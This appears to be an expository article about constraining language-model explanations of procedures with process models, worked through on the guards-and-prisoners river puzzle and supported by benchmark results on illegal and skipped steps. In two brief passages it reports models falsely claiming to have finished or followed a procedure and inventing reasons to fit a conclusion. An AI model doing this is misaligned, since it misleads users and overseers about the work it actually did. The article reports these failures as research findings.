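# Constraining language-model explanations with symbolic process models

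## Explaining a procedure with a language model

A process model is a formal description of a procedure that lists its possible states, the steps between them, the condition each step must meet, and the goals the steps serve. A language model is a program that generates text, and people now ask such programs to explain procedures such as filing an insurance claim or debugging code. Some researchers use process models to constrain these explanations. They want to keep the steps and the reasons given for them correct without restricting the wording.

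*Improving Procedural Skill Explanations via Constrained Generation* (Dass, Bowlin and colleagues, 2026) describes Ivy, an AI coach that answers students' questions in an online graduate course on artificial intelligence. The paper introduces Ivy with the example of a learner who is working on the guards-and-prisoners puzzle and asks, "How do we safely return a guard to the east bank?"

This old puzzle is better known in computer science as missionaries and cannibals. Three guards and three prisoners stand on the east bank of a river and must all reach the west bank. Their boat holds two people and cannot cross empty. Prisoners may never outnumber guards on a bank with at least one guard. The shortest solution takes eleven crossings.

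Suppose the learner has made five crossings. Two guards, two prisoners and the boat are now on the west bank, and one guard and one prisoner are still on the east bank. Here are three answers the learner might get.

| Answer | The step | The reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Send a guard back with a prisoner. That leaves one of each in the west and puts two of each in the east, so neither bank breaks the rule." | Legal | True |
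| "Send a guard back alone. The east bank will then have two guards and one prisoner, so it is safe." | Illegal: one guard stays in the west with two prisoners | True of the east bank, silent about the west |
| "Send a guard back with a prisoner, because the boat cannot cross with fewer than two people." | Legal | False: one person can row |

### Steps and reasons

A learner who follows the last answer in the table makes the correct move, so a program that checked only moves would pass it. But the answer leaves the learner with the false belief that every crossing takes two people. If that were true, each trip back would cancel the trip out, and the west bank could never hold more than two people. The learner could not have reached the current position, which has four people in the west.

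An explanation of a procedure claims that a step is available now and that it is right for a certain reason, and either claim can be false when the other is true. Whether the step is available depends on the rules and on where everyone is standing. Whether it is right for the stated reason depends on the rules and on what the step is for. For example, sending two guards back to the east bank would be legal at this point in the puzzle, but it would undo the fifth crossing, in which two guards rowed west. An explanation that recommended this move as progress would be wrong, even though the move wouldn't break any rule about how many people can be on each bank.

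### How a language model produces the answer

A language model builds its answer out of tokens, which are short words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. Given all the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one token, either the likeliest or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities along the way:

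P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Suppose, for illustration, that the text so far is "Send a guard back" and the model gives the token "with" a probability of 0.7 and "alone" a probability of 0.2. If the software picks the next token at random according to these probabilities, about one answer in five will recommend an illegal move. That answer will read as smoothly as the others, since "alone" is just as grammatical as "with a prisoner". Because every later token depends on the text before it, the model is then likely to produce a plausible defence of sending the guard alone.

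This loop doesn't require the model to count the people on each bank. A trained model may well do something equivalent internally, and many current models write out long stretches of working before they answer, which helps. Training can make an illegal move very unlikely, but it doesn't prohibit one, and a reader can't tell from fluent prose whether the model tracked the position.

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, looked for this gap directly. They gave six models nine kinds of puzzle at increasing difficulty and used a program to simulate each proposed solution. For river crossing, the program checked that each trip carried a permitted number of people, that they had all been on the bank the boat left, and that everyone was safe in the boat and on both banks. At moderate difficulty, the models sometimes stated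 the rules correctly and then broke them.

The same authors give a simple account of why long procedures are harder. If each step is correct with probability p, a plan of L steps succeeds with probability of about p to the power L. For the guards-and-prisoners puzzle, all eleven crossings are correct about 90 per cent of the time when p is 0.99, and about 57 per cent when p is 0.95. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects its own mistakes. Neither assumption is quite true, so the formula is better used to illustrate the problem than to predict success rates.

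Language models can solve many river-crossing puzzles. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a paper from Apple, reported that models did very badly on a stricter variant, in which each "actor" has a personal "agent" and may not be near anyone else's agent unless their own is present. But Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that many of the test cases had no solution, because a boat for three cannot get more than five pairs across. They repeated the experiment with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable cases. The model handled a hundred pairs with a boat for four, a task of up to 200 moves, and had little trouble with a two-person boat. It struggled mainly with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few safe routes exist. The two strongest models in the tests by Utsho and colleagues, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini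 3 Pro, also stayed stable on river crossing, and both already have stronger successors.

A good model in late 2026 will therefore probably give our learner the right move, but the learner has no assurance that this particular answer is correct. The tests above also don't assess the model's reasons. The checking programs read only the list of moves, so they would have given full marks to the answer with the false claim about the boat.

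### States, guards and traces

Software can check an explanation, or limit it in advance, only if the procedure is in a form it can compute with. The usual form is a finite-state machine, which is a fixed list of states and the transitions between them. The procedure is always in exactly one state and can leave it only by a listed transition.

The boat, for example, has two states, "boat in the west" and "boat in the east", and two transitions, "cross east" and "cross west". The transition "cross east" is available only from "boat in the west", so an explanation that describes two eastward crossings in a row contains an error.

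That machine still allows a guard to row off alone and leave a colleague outnumbered. Each transition needs a condition that one or two people are aboard and that neither bank breaks the rule after the crossing. Computer scientists call such a condition a guard, a term unrelated to the guards in the puzzle. The machine can take a transition only when its guard is true.

The guard condition needs a head count. The count can be stored as data alongside the two states, or each arrangement of people and boat can be a state of its own. There can be zero to three guards and zero to three prisoners in the east, and the boat has two possible places, so there are 32 arrangements, of which 20 obey the rule. A program can check them all, which is one reason researchers like the puzzle, but an insurance claim would have too many states to check this way.

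A trace is a sequence of states and transitions, such as "boat in the west, cross east, boat in the east, cross west, boat in the west". Software can record a trace as a procedure runs. A text can also describe one, and each answer to our learner describes a trace of a single step. The text that describes or explains a trace is its narration. The recorded and described traces should agree, but they are separate objects, and someone has to compare them.

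In Ivy's process model, the learner's question leads to a machine called ReturnGuardMechanism. A guard embarks, the boat crosses, the guard disembarks, and the machine reaches a state named SafeConfig. Each transition requires the arrangement to be safe both before and after it; otherwise, the machine moves to a failure state. This condition rules out the lone guard in our example because, although the east bank would be safe afterwards, as the faulty answer says, the west bank would not.

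### Soft and hard constraints

A process model can describe the allowed steps of a procedure perfectly and still not constrain the generated text. Whether it does depends on how the system connects the model to the text.

A soft constraint is a rule that the language model is asked to follow but could break. An instruction in the prompt, such as "never recommend a crossing that leaves guards outnumbered", is a soft constraint. So is the entire state machine, if a developer puts it in the prompt and asks the model to follow it. Soft constraints shift the probabilities of the model's continuations, often a great deal, but illegal continuations remain possible.

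A hard constraint is a rule that software enforces by preventing any output that breaks it from being produced or from reaching the reader. For example, a program might simulate the recommended crossing and withhold any answer that leaves guards outnumbered. The language model could still generate the bad answer, but the learner would never see it. Software can also enforce the rule earlier, by removing forbidden tokens before the model chooses one or by choosing the next step itself.

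A "hard" rule is one that is always enforced, however much or little it covers. A program that rejects every illegal crossing will still accept the answer that wrongly says the boat needs two people, because that answer recommends a legal crossing.

Dass and colleagues say of Ivy, "The wording is flexible, but the logic cannot drift". They base this on the process model, which defines which moves and justifications are valid. The claim requires a hard constraint, but the algorithm they publish imposes a soft one, as defined above. It retrieves relevant parts of the process model, prompts a language model to answer from them, and then prompts it again to improve and trim the answer. No step compares the finished text with the state machine. The constraint may be very effective, but that has to be measured, and it would not guarantee that the logic never drifts.

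### Where the idea comes from

People wanted software to explain its own procedures long before language models existed. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, an expert system that advised doctors on drugs for serious infections. An expert system reasons from rules that its builders get from specialists. When MYCIN requested a piece of information, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule that required it. Typing WHY again showed the next step in the chain of reasoning towards the program's top goal. Scott, Clancey and colleagues gave a practical motive for this in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, which is that experts are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions.

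William Clancey, one of that group, used MYCIN's rules as the basis of a tutoring program called GUIDON, but explanations that quoted the rules helped students surprisingly little. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey argued that the rules were compressed versions of deeper models of disease, so justifying a rule required knowledge that the rule didn't contain. His best-known example is a rule against giving tetracycline to young children. The rule is easy to state and apply, but it leaves out the reason, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and teeth and discolours them.

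One remedy was to write the missing knowledge down. Clancey and Letsinger's *NEOMYCIN* reorganised MYCIN's knowledge for teaching and represented the strategy of diagnosis explicitly, separate from the medical facts. Clancey also became more cautious about how he described such representations. As a young researcher he had labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but he later wrote that a more accurate label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know." The same caution applies to any process model, because it contains what its authors put there.

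Other researchers centred their descriptions on goals and procedures. *Constructing Evaluation Datasets for Procedural Reasoning* (Elshabrawy, Dass and Goel, 2026) traces this approach to work on "generic tasks", based on the idea that a model of expertise should include goals and procedures as well as facts, and relates it to tutoring systems that model each step of a student's problem-solving. The Task-Method-Knowledge (TMK) model came out of this tradition and appears in work by Eleni Stroulia from 1994.

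Murdock (1998), in *Prolegomena to a Task-Method-Knowledge Theory of Cognition*, uses school arithmetic to explain tasks, methods and knowledge. Adding some three-digit numbers is a task. Long addition is a method for that task, and it repeats smaller tasks, such as adding a column and carrying the remainder. A person can add a column by more than one method, including counting on their fingers. Knowledge supplies the concepts that tasks and methods rely on, such as digits and columns.

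Researchers used these models early on to let software explain itself. In the mid-1990s, a group at Georgia Tech was building Interactive Kritik, a design program that kept a trace of each problem-solving episode and used it to explain its decisions. *Meta-Case-Based Reasoning* describes later work that gave programs TMK models of themselves so that they could revise their own abilities.

As recently as 2022, a system could give such explanations without generating prose. Goel, Sikka and colleagues (2022), in *Explanation as Question Answering based on a Task Model*, built AskJill to answer questions about Skillsync, a service that matches companies' training needs with college courses. A trained classifier identified the type of question, a set of rules turned the question into a database query, and the program returned a stored answer in conversational wording. If a user asked the reason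 for completing a training request, AskJill looked up the goal recorded for that task. It could retrieve the wrong entry, but it could not invent a new reason. It could answer only from what its builders had stored, which at that stage covered Skillsync's tasks and vocabulary.

Language models removed that limit but brought back the risk. In *Combining Cognitive and Generative AI for Self-explanation in Interactive AI Agents*, Sushri, Dass and colleagues (2024) wrote a TMK model of VERA, a program that students use to build and simulate ecological systems. Their explanation module retrieved the TMK entries most similar to a user's question and had GPT-3.5 Turbo compose an answer from them. Users could now ask questions in their own words and get fluent, tailored replies. However, the language model generated the reasons in those replies one token at a time, whereas earlier systems had looked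 them up.

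## Process models and what counts as a valid step or justification

When a language model writes the reasons in an explanation, someone has to decide which reasons are acceptable, and that decision must be exact for a program to apply it. A process model makes it exact by specifying which steps exist, when each is available and what each is for.

### A guarded state machine in full

A guarded state machine consists of:

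- a finite set of states, including a start state, at least one success state and at least one failure state;
- a set of variables, each with a starting value;
- a finite set of transitions, each of the form (source, guard, operation, target).

The source and target are states. The guard is a condition on the variables, and the operation changes their values. Because guard conditions depend on the variables, the state alone doesn't settle what can happen next. The machine's full state is a pair (q, v), where q is the state and v is the list of current values. One rule governs every move:

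If (q, g, op, q′) is a transition and g is true of v, the machine may go from (q, v) to (q′, op(v)).

Katoen's *Model Checking* (2019), a lecture course on verifying systems by exploring their states, gives this rule for what computer scientists call program graphs. It also shows how to unfold such a graph into a plain machine with a separate state for every combination of state and variable values. The unfolded machine is usually enormous. A person can read a guarded graph with ten states, three true-or-false variables and five single-digit variables, but its unfolded version has 10 × 2³ × 10⁵ states, or eight million (the lecture slide omits a zero).

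Removing the variables and guard conditions from a process model leaves only the order of steps, which *Active Inference of Extended Finite State Machine Models with Registers and Guards* (2026) calls the control machine. For the river puzzle, that order is "cross west, cross east, cross west" and so on. An explanation can follow this order and still include an invalid step, such as a crossing that leaves one of the puzzle's guards outnumbered.

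Designers differ over when to test the condition. In Katoen's rule, the test comes before the operation. In *HEXIS*, WorldBuilder013 and Li (2026) turn written instructions for AI agents into guarded machines. These machines perform a state's operation first, then test the conditions on the new values and take the first transition whose condition is true. The order hardly matters for the puzzle, since anyone can work out the new head count before the boat leaves, but it does matter for operations whose results nobody can predict, such as a database search or a question to a customer.

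### The puzzle, with every count

Let G and P be the numbers of guards and prisoners on the east bank, so the west bank has 3 − G guards and 3 − P prisoners. A third variable records which bank the boat is at. The University of New South Wales course slides *Introduction to Prolog III* (2019) split the test of a boatload into three parts. The boatload must be possible (one or two people), feasible (enough guards and prisoners are on the boat's bank) and legal (nobody comes to harm). The guard condition requires all three.

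A bank is safe if it has no guards or at least as many guards as prisoners. In symbols:

East bank: G = 0 or G ≥ P

West bank: G = 3 or G ≤ P

Both lines hold exactly when all the guards are on one bank (G = 0 or G = 3) or each bank has equal numbers of the two groups (G = P). There are 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 such head counts and two places for the boat, which gives the 20 safe arrangements mentioned earlier.

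At the start everyone is in the east with the boat. There are five possible boatloads.

| Boatload going west | East bank afterwards | West bank afterwards | Legal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guard | 2 guards, 3 prisoners | 1 guard, 0 prisoners | No, east is unsafe |
| Two guards | 1 guard, 3 prisoners | 2 guards, 0 prisoners | No, east is unsafe |
| One prisoner | 3 guards, 2 prisoners | 0 guards, 1 prisoner | Yes |
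| Two prisoners | 3 guards, 1 prisoner | 0 guards, 2 prisoners | Yes |
| One of each | 2 guards, 2 prisoners | 1 guard, 1 prisoner | Yes |

Suppose one of each has crossed. Someone now has to bring the boat back.

| Boatload going east | East bank afterwards | West bank afterwards | Legal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guard | 3 guards, 2 prisoners | 0 guards, 1 prisoner | Yes |
| The prisoner | 2 guards, 3 prisoners | 1 guard, 0 prisoners | No, east is unsafe |
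| Both | 3 guards, 3 prisoners | Nobody | Yes, but this is the starting position |

The exception for a bank with no guards is easy to overlook. In a transcript of the Georgia Tech lesson on this puzzle, *Semantic Networks*, the instructor says that guards must at least equal prisoners on each bank. The instructor then accepts two prisoners as a legal first boatload, although this puts two prisoners and no guards on the west bank. Students understand what the instructor means, but a program that applied the rule literally would allow only one opening move, a guard and a prisoner together. Neither could then return alone without breaking the rule, so the program would conclude that the puzzle has no solution.

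### Valid traces and valid steps

A trace lists full states and the transitions between them. (Katoen calls this an "execution" and, in that course, uses "trace" only for what an observer can see of it.) A trace is valid if it begins in the start state with the starting values and every move obeys the rule above. A valid trace is successful if it ends in a success state. When a learner asks about a position in the middle of the puzzle, the trace starts from that position instead.

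A step is valid if the process model contains that transition and its guard condition holds in the current full state. In the learner's position from the opening example, one guard and one prisoner are in the east, and two guards and two prisoners are in the west with the boat. Five boatloads are possible. Sending a lone guard, a lone prisoner or two prisoners would break the safety rule. Sending one guard and one prisoner is legal and would leave one of each in the west. Sending two guards is also legal, though it would undo the crossing the learner has just made.

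Checking each position against the safety rule is not enough to show that a trace is valid. Of the 20 safe arrangements, only 16 can be reached by legal crossings. For example, three guards alone in the east with the boat would be safe, but no legal crossing leads there. The last trip would have had to bring a guard back from a bank where three prisoners already outnumbered the guards. An explanation that includes this position therefore contains an error, even if every position in it satisfies the safety rule.

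### The fields of a TMK model

The Task-Method-Knowledge (TMK) model behind Ivy puts these ingredients into a structured text file. Dass and colleagues print parts of the file for the puzzle. Its main task has these fields:

| Task field | What it holds | Entry for the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| name | A label for the goal | TransportPassengersAcrossRiver |
| description | The goal in English | "Safely move guards and prisoners across the river." |
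| inputParameters | What the task starts from | An initial configuration |
| outputParameters | What it produces | A final configuration |
| given | What must be true beforehand | The initial configuration is safe |
| makes | What must be true afterwards | The final configuration is safe |
| means | The method that achieves the goal, and the values to pass to it | A machine called GPPsolution |

The "makes" entry is weak because the published condition is already true at the start, when everyone is standing on the starting bank in a safe configuration. Dass and colleagues deliberately left the final configuration open so that the same task could begin from any safe position. The goal of getting everyone across appears in the name and the description, and presumably in GPPsolution, which they describe as encoding a complete plan. But a program that compared an explanation's stated purpose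 with "makes" alone could not distinguish a real solution from a plan that only moves one prisoner back and forth.

The Method component holds the state machines. ReturnGuardMechanism, the one that answers the learner's question, has three inputs: a boat, a guard and a configuration. Its output is a new configuration. Its five states are:

- RG_S0, the start state, which performs EmbarkGuard;
- RG_S1, which performs Cross;
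- RG_S2, which performs DisembarkGuard;
- RG_S3, the success state, which stands for the subgoal SafeConfig;
- RG_Fail, the failure state.

The machine moves forward from state i if safe(Sᵢ) and safe(Sᵢ₊₁) are both true, and goes to RG_Fail if either is false. Exactly one of these conditions always holds, so the machine never gets stuck or has more than one possible transition. Dass and colleagues attach operations to states, as HEXIS does, whereas the formal definition above attaches them to transitions. Both styles can describe the same procedures.

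The Knowledge component defines the terms that the other components use. Its concepts include guard, prisoner, boat and configuration. A guard is a kind of passenger. A configuration has two properties, the left bank and the right bank, each with a count of guards and a count of prisoners. An instance gives a concept particular values. For example, the instance initialConfiguration has no guards or prisoners on the left bank and three of each on the right. Relations connect concepts, as in "a boat can carry a passenger".

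The printed configuration has no field for the boat, so it isn't enough on its own to decide which steps are valid. In our learner's position, one guard and one prisoner are in the east, the boat is in the west, and six more crossings remain. With the same head counts but the boat in the east, the last two people could row over and finish. ReturnGuardMechanism takes the boat as a separate input, so its position can come from there.

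The schema isn't specific to puzzles. For version spaces, a machine-learning method that adjusts a rule as it sees examples, one set of conditions allows the rule to become broader only if a rule already exists, the new example is positive, and the rule doesn't yet cover that example. *Developing Models of Procedural Skills using an AI-assisted Text-to-Model Approach* (Dass, Puri and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the schema that requires such a condition on every transition. This version also has fields for what a method needs beforehand and provides afterwards.

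### Running ReturnGuardMechanism

The table shows the machine bringing the guard back on the second crossing of the puzzle. Sᵢ is the position when the machine enters state i.

| State entered | East bank | In the boat | West bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| RG_S0 | 2 guards, 2 prisoners | Nobody | 1 guard, 1 prisoner |
| RG_S1 | 2 guards, 2 prisoners | 1 guard | 1 prisoner |
| RG_S2 | 2 guards, 2 prisoners | 1 guard | 1 prisoner |
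| RG_S3 | 3 guards, 2 prisoners | Nobody | 1 prisoner |

Both banks are safe in every row, so the machine reaches SafeConfig. At the learner's position, after five crossings, the machine instead goes to RG_Fail as soon as a guard boards alone, because that leaves one guard and two prisoners on the west bank.

The correct boatload at that point is a guard and a prisoner. The published machine has no input for a prisoner, so it can rule out the wrong answer but can't produce the right one. Ivy's sample answer handles this with an instruction to the learner to "reconsider the passenger choice" if the first check fails. Another part of the TMK model may cover the two-person return, but ReturnGuardMechanism as printed doesn't.

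The failure state also complicates the definition of a valid step. The model contains a transition to RG_Fail whose condition is true when a guard boards alone, so moving into failure is a valid step. This allows an explanation to correctly warn a learner that "if you send the guard alone, the attempt fails." But recommending a step also implies that it belongs to a trace that ends in success, so a checker must distinguish recommendations from warnings.

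Before this schema, Ivy used a looser version that Dass and colleagues call TMK-Basic. It would reduce the whole machine to something like "move a guard back while keeping the configuration safe." That description has no list of states, no failure branch and no condition that a program can evaluate, so it doesn't define a set of valid traces. A good language model may well draw a correct answer from it, but software would have nothing to test the answer against.

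### Valid justifications

Researchers in automated planning have worked out what a reason for an action should contain. *Argument Schemes for Explainable Planning* (2020) gives a pattern with three premises: the action's precondition holds now, performing the action leads to a certain next state, and the action achieves a goal. From these it follows that we *should* perform the action. The first premise alone supports only the weaker conclusion that we *can* perform it, which is the conclusion of the pattern in *Argument Schemes and Dialogue for Explainable Planning* (2021).

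A good explanation of a step usually gives both the guard condition that permits it and the goal it serves. A valid justification is a stated reason that matches the guard condition, subgoal or goal that the process model attaches to the step. For the guard's return on the second crossing, "both banks stay safe" matches the guard condition, and "this gets a guard back to the east bank" matches the parent goal, ReturnGuard.

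A reason that states only part of a condition, such as the faulty answer's statement that the east bank would be safe, cannot justify a step when the rest of the condition is false. If the step were valid, the same reason would only be incomplete.

It is harder to test whether a step serves a purpose than whether it is allowed. The Georgia Tech lesson distinguishes "legal" moves from "productive" ones. Sending one prisoner west first is legal, but only that prisoner can row back, so after two crossings the learner is back at the start. Students evidently need help with this distinction. In *Enhanced Question-Answering for Skill-based learning using Knowledge-based AI and Generative AI*, Dass, Madhusudhana and colleagues (2025) tested an early version of Ivy with questions that included one about what makes a state productive as well as legal.

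A stricter account of purpose would require each action to be necessary to the plan. *ACPBench* (2024), a set of test questions about planning, uses "justification" in this sense. If the pointless trip, one prisoner over and back, is added to the start of an eleven-crossing solution, all thirteen crossings are legal and the plan still works. Removing only the first crossing would leave the boat on the wrong bank, so a test that removed one action at a time would miss the waste. Removing the first two together leaves a working plan. An action is "perfectly justified" if no group of actions containing it can be removed without making the plan fail. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) takes this term from earlier work by Fink and Yang.

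That standard can be hard to apply. ACPBench notes that deciding whether every action in a plan is necessary is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method is fast on all large cases, though single actions and adjacent pairs are quick to check. The matching definition is easier to apply because it only compares a stated purpose with one already recorded. Such a record can be detailed. The planner in *Narrative Planning* (2014), for example, tracks the intended effect of each action a character takes and the goal that effect serves. However, matching will accept a faithful explanation of a wasted trip if the model gives each crossing its own purpose.

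### When an explanation is complete

An explanation can still omit something the learner needs even if every step and justification in it is valid. Korman and Khemlani observe in *Explanatory Completeness* that explanations have no bound in principle, although people prefer complete ones in practice. In their experiments, they gave people chains of causes and had them choose questions about the links.

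A process model can be used to decide when an explanation is complete. A complete explanation describes every transition between the question's starting and ending positions, and gives the condition and goal for each. Completeness also depends on the level of detail, because in TMK models, as Goel and colleagues describe them, a method divides its task into subtasks that have methods of their own. For example, "Return the guard" is one step at the level of the whole puzzle but three steps inside ReturnGuardMechanism. An explanation for a learner who is solving the puzzle doesn't need to include details from the lower level, such as the guard getting out of the boat.

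### Hard cases

The earlier answer recommended the correct boatload, a guard and a prisoner, "because the boat cannot cross with fewer than two people". The step is valid, but the justification isn't, because the reason matches no condition or goal. A program could call the reason *false* if the model contained the rule that one or two people may cross. The entries that Dass and colleagues print contain no such rule, so the reason is only *unsupported* when checked against those entries alone.

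Another reason for a return crossing is "Someone has to row back, because the boat can't cross empty and people are still waiting in the east." This is true and may be what a puzzled beginner needs, but ReturnGuardMechanism doesn't contain it. The machine attaches safety and the return of a guard to these steps, but nothing about who is waiting for the boat. This reason therefore fails the definition in the same way as the false one about the boat.

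A reason can be judged "not a valid justification" because the process model contradicts it or because the model doesn't cover it. A checker that rejects every reason absent from the model will exclude false reasons, but also some true ones. For example, a checker that relied on MYCIN's tetracycline rule would have rejected the best explanation of that rule, the drug's effect on growing teeth. To fix this, someone has to notice the missing reason and add it to the model.

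Jin, Dass and Goel (2026), in *From Explanation to Diagnosis*, point out that a TMK model encodes only the correct procedure, so it can show that a learner's reason fails to match but not what the learner was thinking. They added a separate record of likely misconceptions and used it to classify 22 wrong answers to course quizzes. Ten answers violated a required condition or claimed the wrong effect for a step, and three left out a subgoal, put subgoals in the wrong order or applied the wrong technique. The rest were gaps in knowledge and slips of notation. The sample is small, but it suggests that mistakes about conditions and effects are at least as much of a problem as mistakes in sequence.

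Omitted steps need more than a yes-or-no judgment. Suppose an explanation contains the instruction "Send one of each across, then send two prisoners." Taken literally, the boat goes west twice in a row, which is invalid. A charitable reader will assume somebody brought the boat back. If the guard did, the second trip ends with three guards in the east and three prisoners in the west. If both people did, it ends with three guards and one prisoner in the east. Both versions are legal, but they leave the learner in different positions. Omitting the moment when a guard disembarks is harmless, because the machine allows only one way to fill the gap.

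WorldBuilder013 and Li test whether a step is compulsory by deleting every state that performs the operation and checking whether a successful end is still reachable from the start. Deleting Cross from ReturnGuardMechanism cuts off SafeConfig, so every successful trace must include Cross. A similar deletion shows whether one operation must come before another. The test uses the graph of states but ignores guard conditions, so it can miss a step that is compulsory only because of the values those conditions check.

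Two different sequences of moves can both be valid. If a guard and a prisoner cross and the guard returns, three guards and two prisoners are in the east with the boat, and one prisoner is in the west. If two prisoners cross and one returns, the position is the same. The Georgia Tech instructor tells students that it doesn't matter how they got there. The puzzle has four shortest solutions, so a checker that compared explanations with a single stored answer would wrongly reject the other three.

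Words such as "must" and "only" change what has to be checked. "You can start with one of each" is a claim about one trace, while "you must start with one of each" is a claim about every successful trace. The second claim is false because starting with two prisoners also works. But at our learner's position, "you must send back one of each" is correct. Every solution includes that crossing, since the only other legal move leads back to an earlier position.

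### What "cannot drift" requires

With these definitions, the claim by Dass and colleagues that "the wording is flexible, but the logic cannot drift" becomes precise. However the language model phrases its narration, every step it presents as available must be a valid step, and every reason it gives must be a valid justification. A guarantee of that needs four conditions:

1. **The process model is right.** Its states, guard conditions and goals describe the real procedure. If a developer encoded the safety rule as the Georgia Tech instructor phrased it, a system could meet the other three conditions and tell learners, fluently and consistently, that the puzzle is impossible.
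2. **The software tests guard conditions on the true state.** If it has the boat on the wrong bank, it may tell our learner that the last guard and prisoner can row across and finish.
3. **Enforcement is hard.** Software blocks every invalid step. Otherwise the language model can have the correct machine and the correct position in its prompt and still recommend sending the guard alone.
4. **The text matches the permitted trace.** The software may select the right boatload, and the language model may then explain that the boat needs two people.

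WorldBuilder013 and Li state conditions closely related to the first three, but for choosing an agent's next action. They write that supplying requirements as context "influences this choice but does not enforce it", and claim that a machine removes a decision from the language model only where someone has encoded the requirement faithfully and established its condition correctly. Explanations also need the fourth condition, because a reader sees the text and not the trace.

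Together, the conditions connect the text of an explanation to the correct procedure. The text describes the permitted trace (condition 4), that trace obeys the guard conditions (condition 3), the software evaluated those guard conditions for the learner's actual position (condition 2), and obeying them amounts to carrying out the procedure correctly (condition 1). For the reasons in an explanation to be valid as well, the process model must attach the right goals to each step, and every clause that begins with "because" must match the trace.

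## What goes wrong without a process constraint

According to *One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026), the usual way to have a language model follow a procedure is to put the whole procedure in the prompt and let the model carry it out. This is a soft constraint, so the model can depart from the procedure at any point. It can take an illegal step, skip a step, take steps out of order, or act before making a required check. It can also report following a procedure that it never ran, or invent a reason to fit a conclusion. Using a stronger model makes some of these failures rare, but not all.

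### Illegal steps

A step is illegal if the process model doesn't contain it or if its guard condition is false in the current state. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example from Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third as a spare. The player may move only one disc at a time and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. In a seven-disc puzzle, Qwen3-4B, a small model, wrote 22 correct moves and then put disc 5 on top of disc 3, which is smaller. After 40 more moves, its output stated at move 63 that every disc had arrived, although a legal solution takes at least 127 moves.

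The frequency of such errors depends heavily on the model. *LUDOBENCH* (2026) tested how models choose moves in the board game Ludo, with the rules in the prompt. DeepSeek-Chat and Claude 3.5 Haiku chose illegal moves less than 1 per cent of the time, and Qwen-2.5-7B did so about 40 per cent of the time. A low average can hide a high error rate in some positions. Qwen-Plus chose illegal moves 4 per cent of the time overall, but 43 per cent of the time when the roll would carry a piece past the finishing square. A piece must land on that square exactly, so the model had to check this condition as well as know how pieces move.

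In 2025, researchers argued over whether errors like these revealed a basic limit of language models. *The Illusion of Thinking* reported that accuracy on Tower of Hanoi and other puzzles collapsed to near zero beyond a certain size, even for "reasoning" models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Besides objecting to the unsolvable river-crossing cases, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) pointed out that the Hanoi test required models to write out very long lists of moves, since 15 discs take 32,767. When the critics asked instead for a short program that prints the moves, models including Claude Opus 4 and o3 succeeded with very high accuracy. This test was preliminary, and writing a program is a different task from tracking the discs by hand, but the models evidently had the procedure available.

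That dispute concerned models that are now old. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave language models 360 new planning tasks, including stacking up to 477 blocks and controlling lifts. The models had no outside tools, and a separate program discarded any invalid plan. GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, more than the 234 solved by the best conventional planning program. Some of the valid plans had more than 200 steps, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729.

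Corrêa and colleagues also replaced every meaningful name in the tasks with a random string. This left the logic unchanged, but GPT-5's score fell from 205 to 152. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell much less, to 231. Weaker models seem to rely more on what the words suggest, which is a poor guide when a procedure has unusual rules.

Results still vary between recent models. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97 per cent of another set of planning tasks by itself, and adding a formal planner made almost no difference. GPT-5.4 did much better with the planner than alone, solving 100 per cent of the tasks in three of the four categories.

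Language models still give illegal answers to harder puzzles. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) includes tests on very difficult Sudokus and mazes. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 solved none of 200 puzzles of either kind. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 54 per cent of 50 Sudokus and 26 per cent of 50 mazes. Many of the Sudoku failures were blank because the model ran out of tokens or the connection failed. Of the wrong grids that the models returned, 12 from GPT-6.1 Sol, four from GPT-6 Astra and three from Claude Opus 5.5 broke a row, column or box rule, which a few lines of code would have caught.

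### Skipped and misordered steps

A trace skips a step if it leaves out one that every successful trace must include. It misorders steps if it contains the right ones in an order the process model doesn't allow.

Most evidence on these failures comes from agents, which are language models that can call outside programs, known as tools, and decide what to do next from the results. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 1,811 tasks in ten domains. Each task involved following a standard operating procedure (SOP), an organisation's written instructions for carrying out a task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 drafted the procedures, data and tools, and human experts checked them. The team then made some of the procedures messier, as real ones are, by adding irrelevant background or tools that looked alike. The tools returned stored results, so every agent faced the same conditions.

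Nandi and colleagues built two agents on Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2. One simply called tools, while the other, a "ReAct" agent, alternated written reasoning with tool calls. They succeeded on 27 and 48 per cent of tasks respectively, with a huge spread between domains. Here are seven of the ten:

| Domain | Tool-calling agent | ReAct agent |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft inspection | 1% | 87% |
| Dangerous goods | 59% | 80% |
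| Email intent | 31% | 60% |
| Business verification | 19% | 36% |
| Content flagging | 0% | 10% |
| Customer service | 14% | 3% |
| Patient intake | 0% | 0% |

Both agents in the aircraft study had the same language model and instructions, so the software around a model can evidently matter as much as the model. Experts' ratings of each procedure's complexity barely predicted success, so a procedure that looks easy to a person isn't necessarily safe to hand over to an agent.

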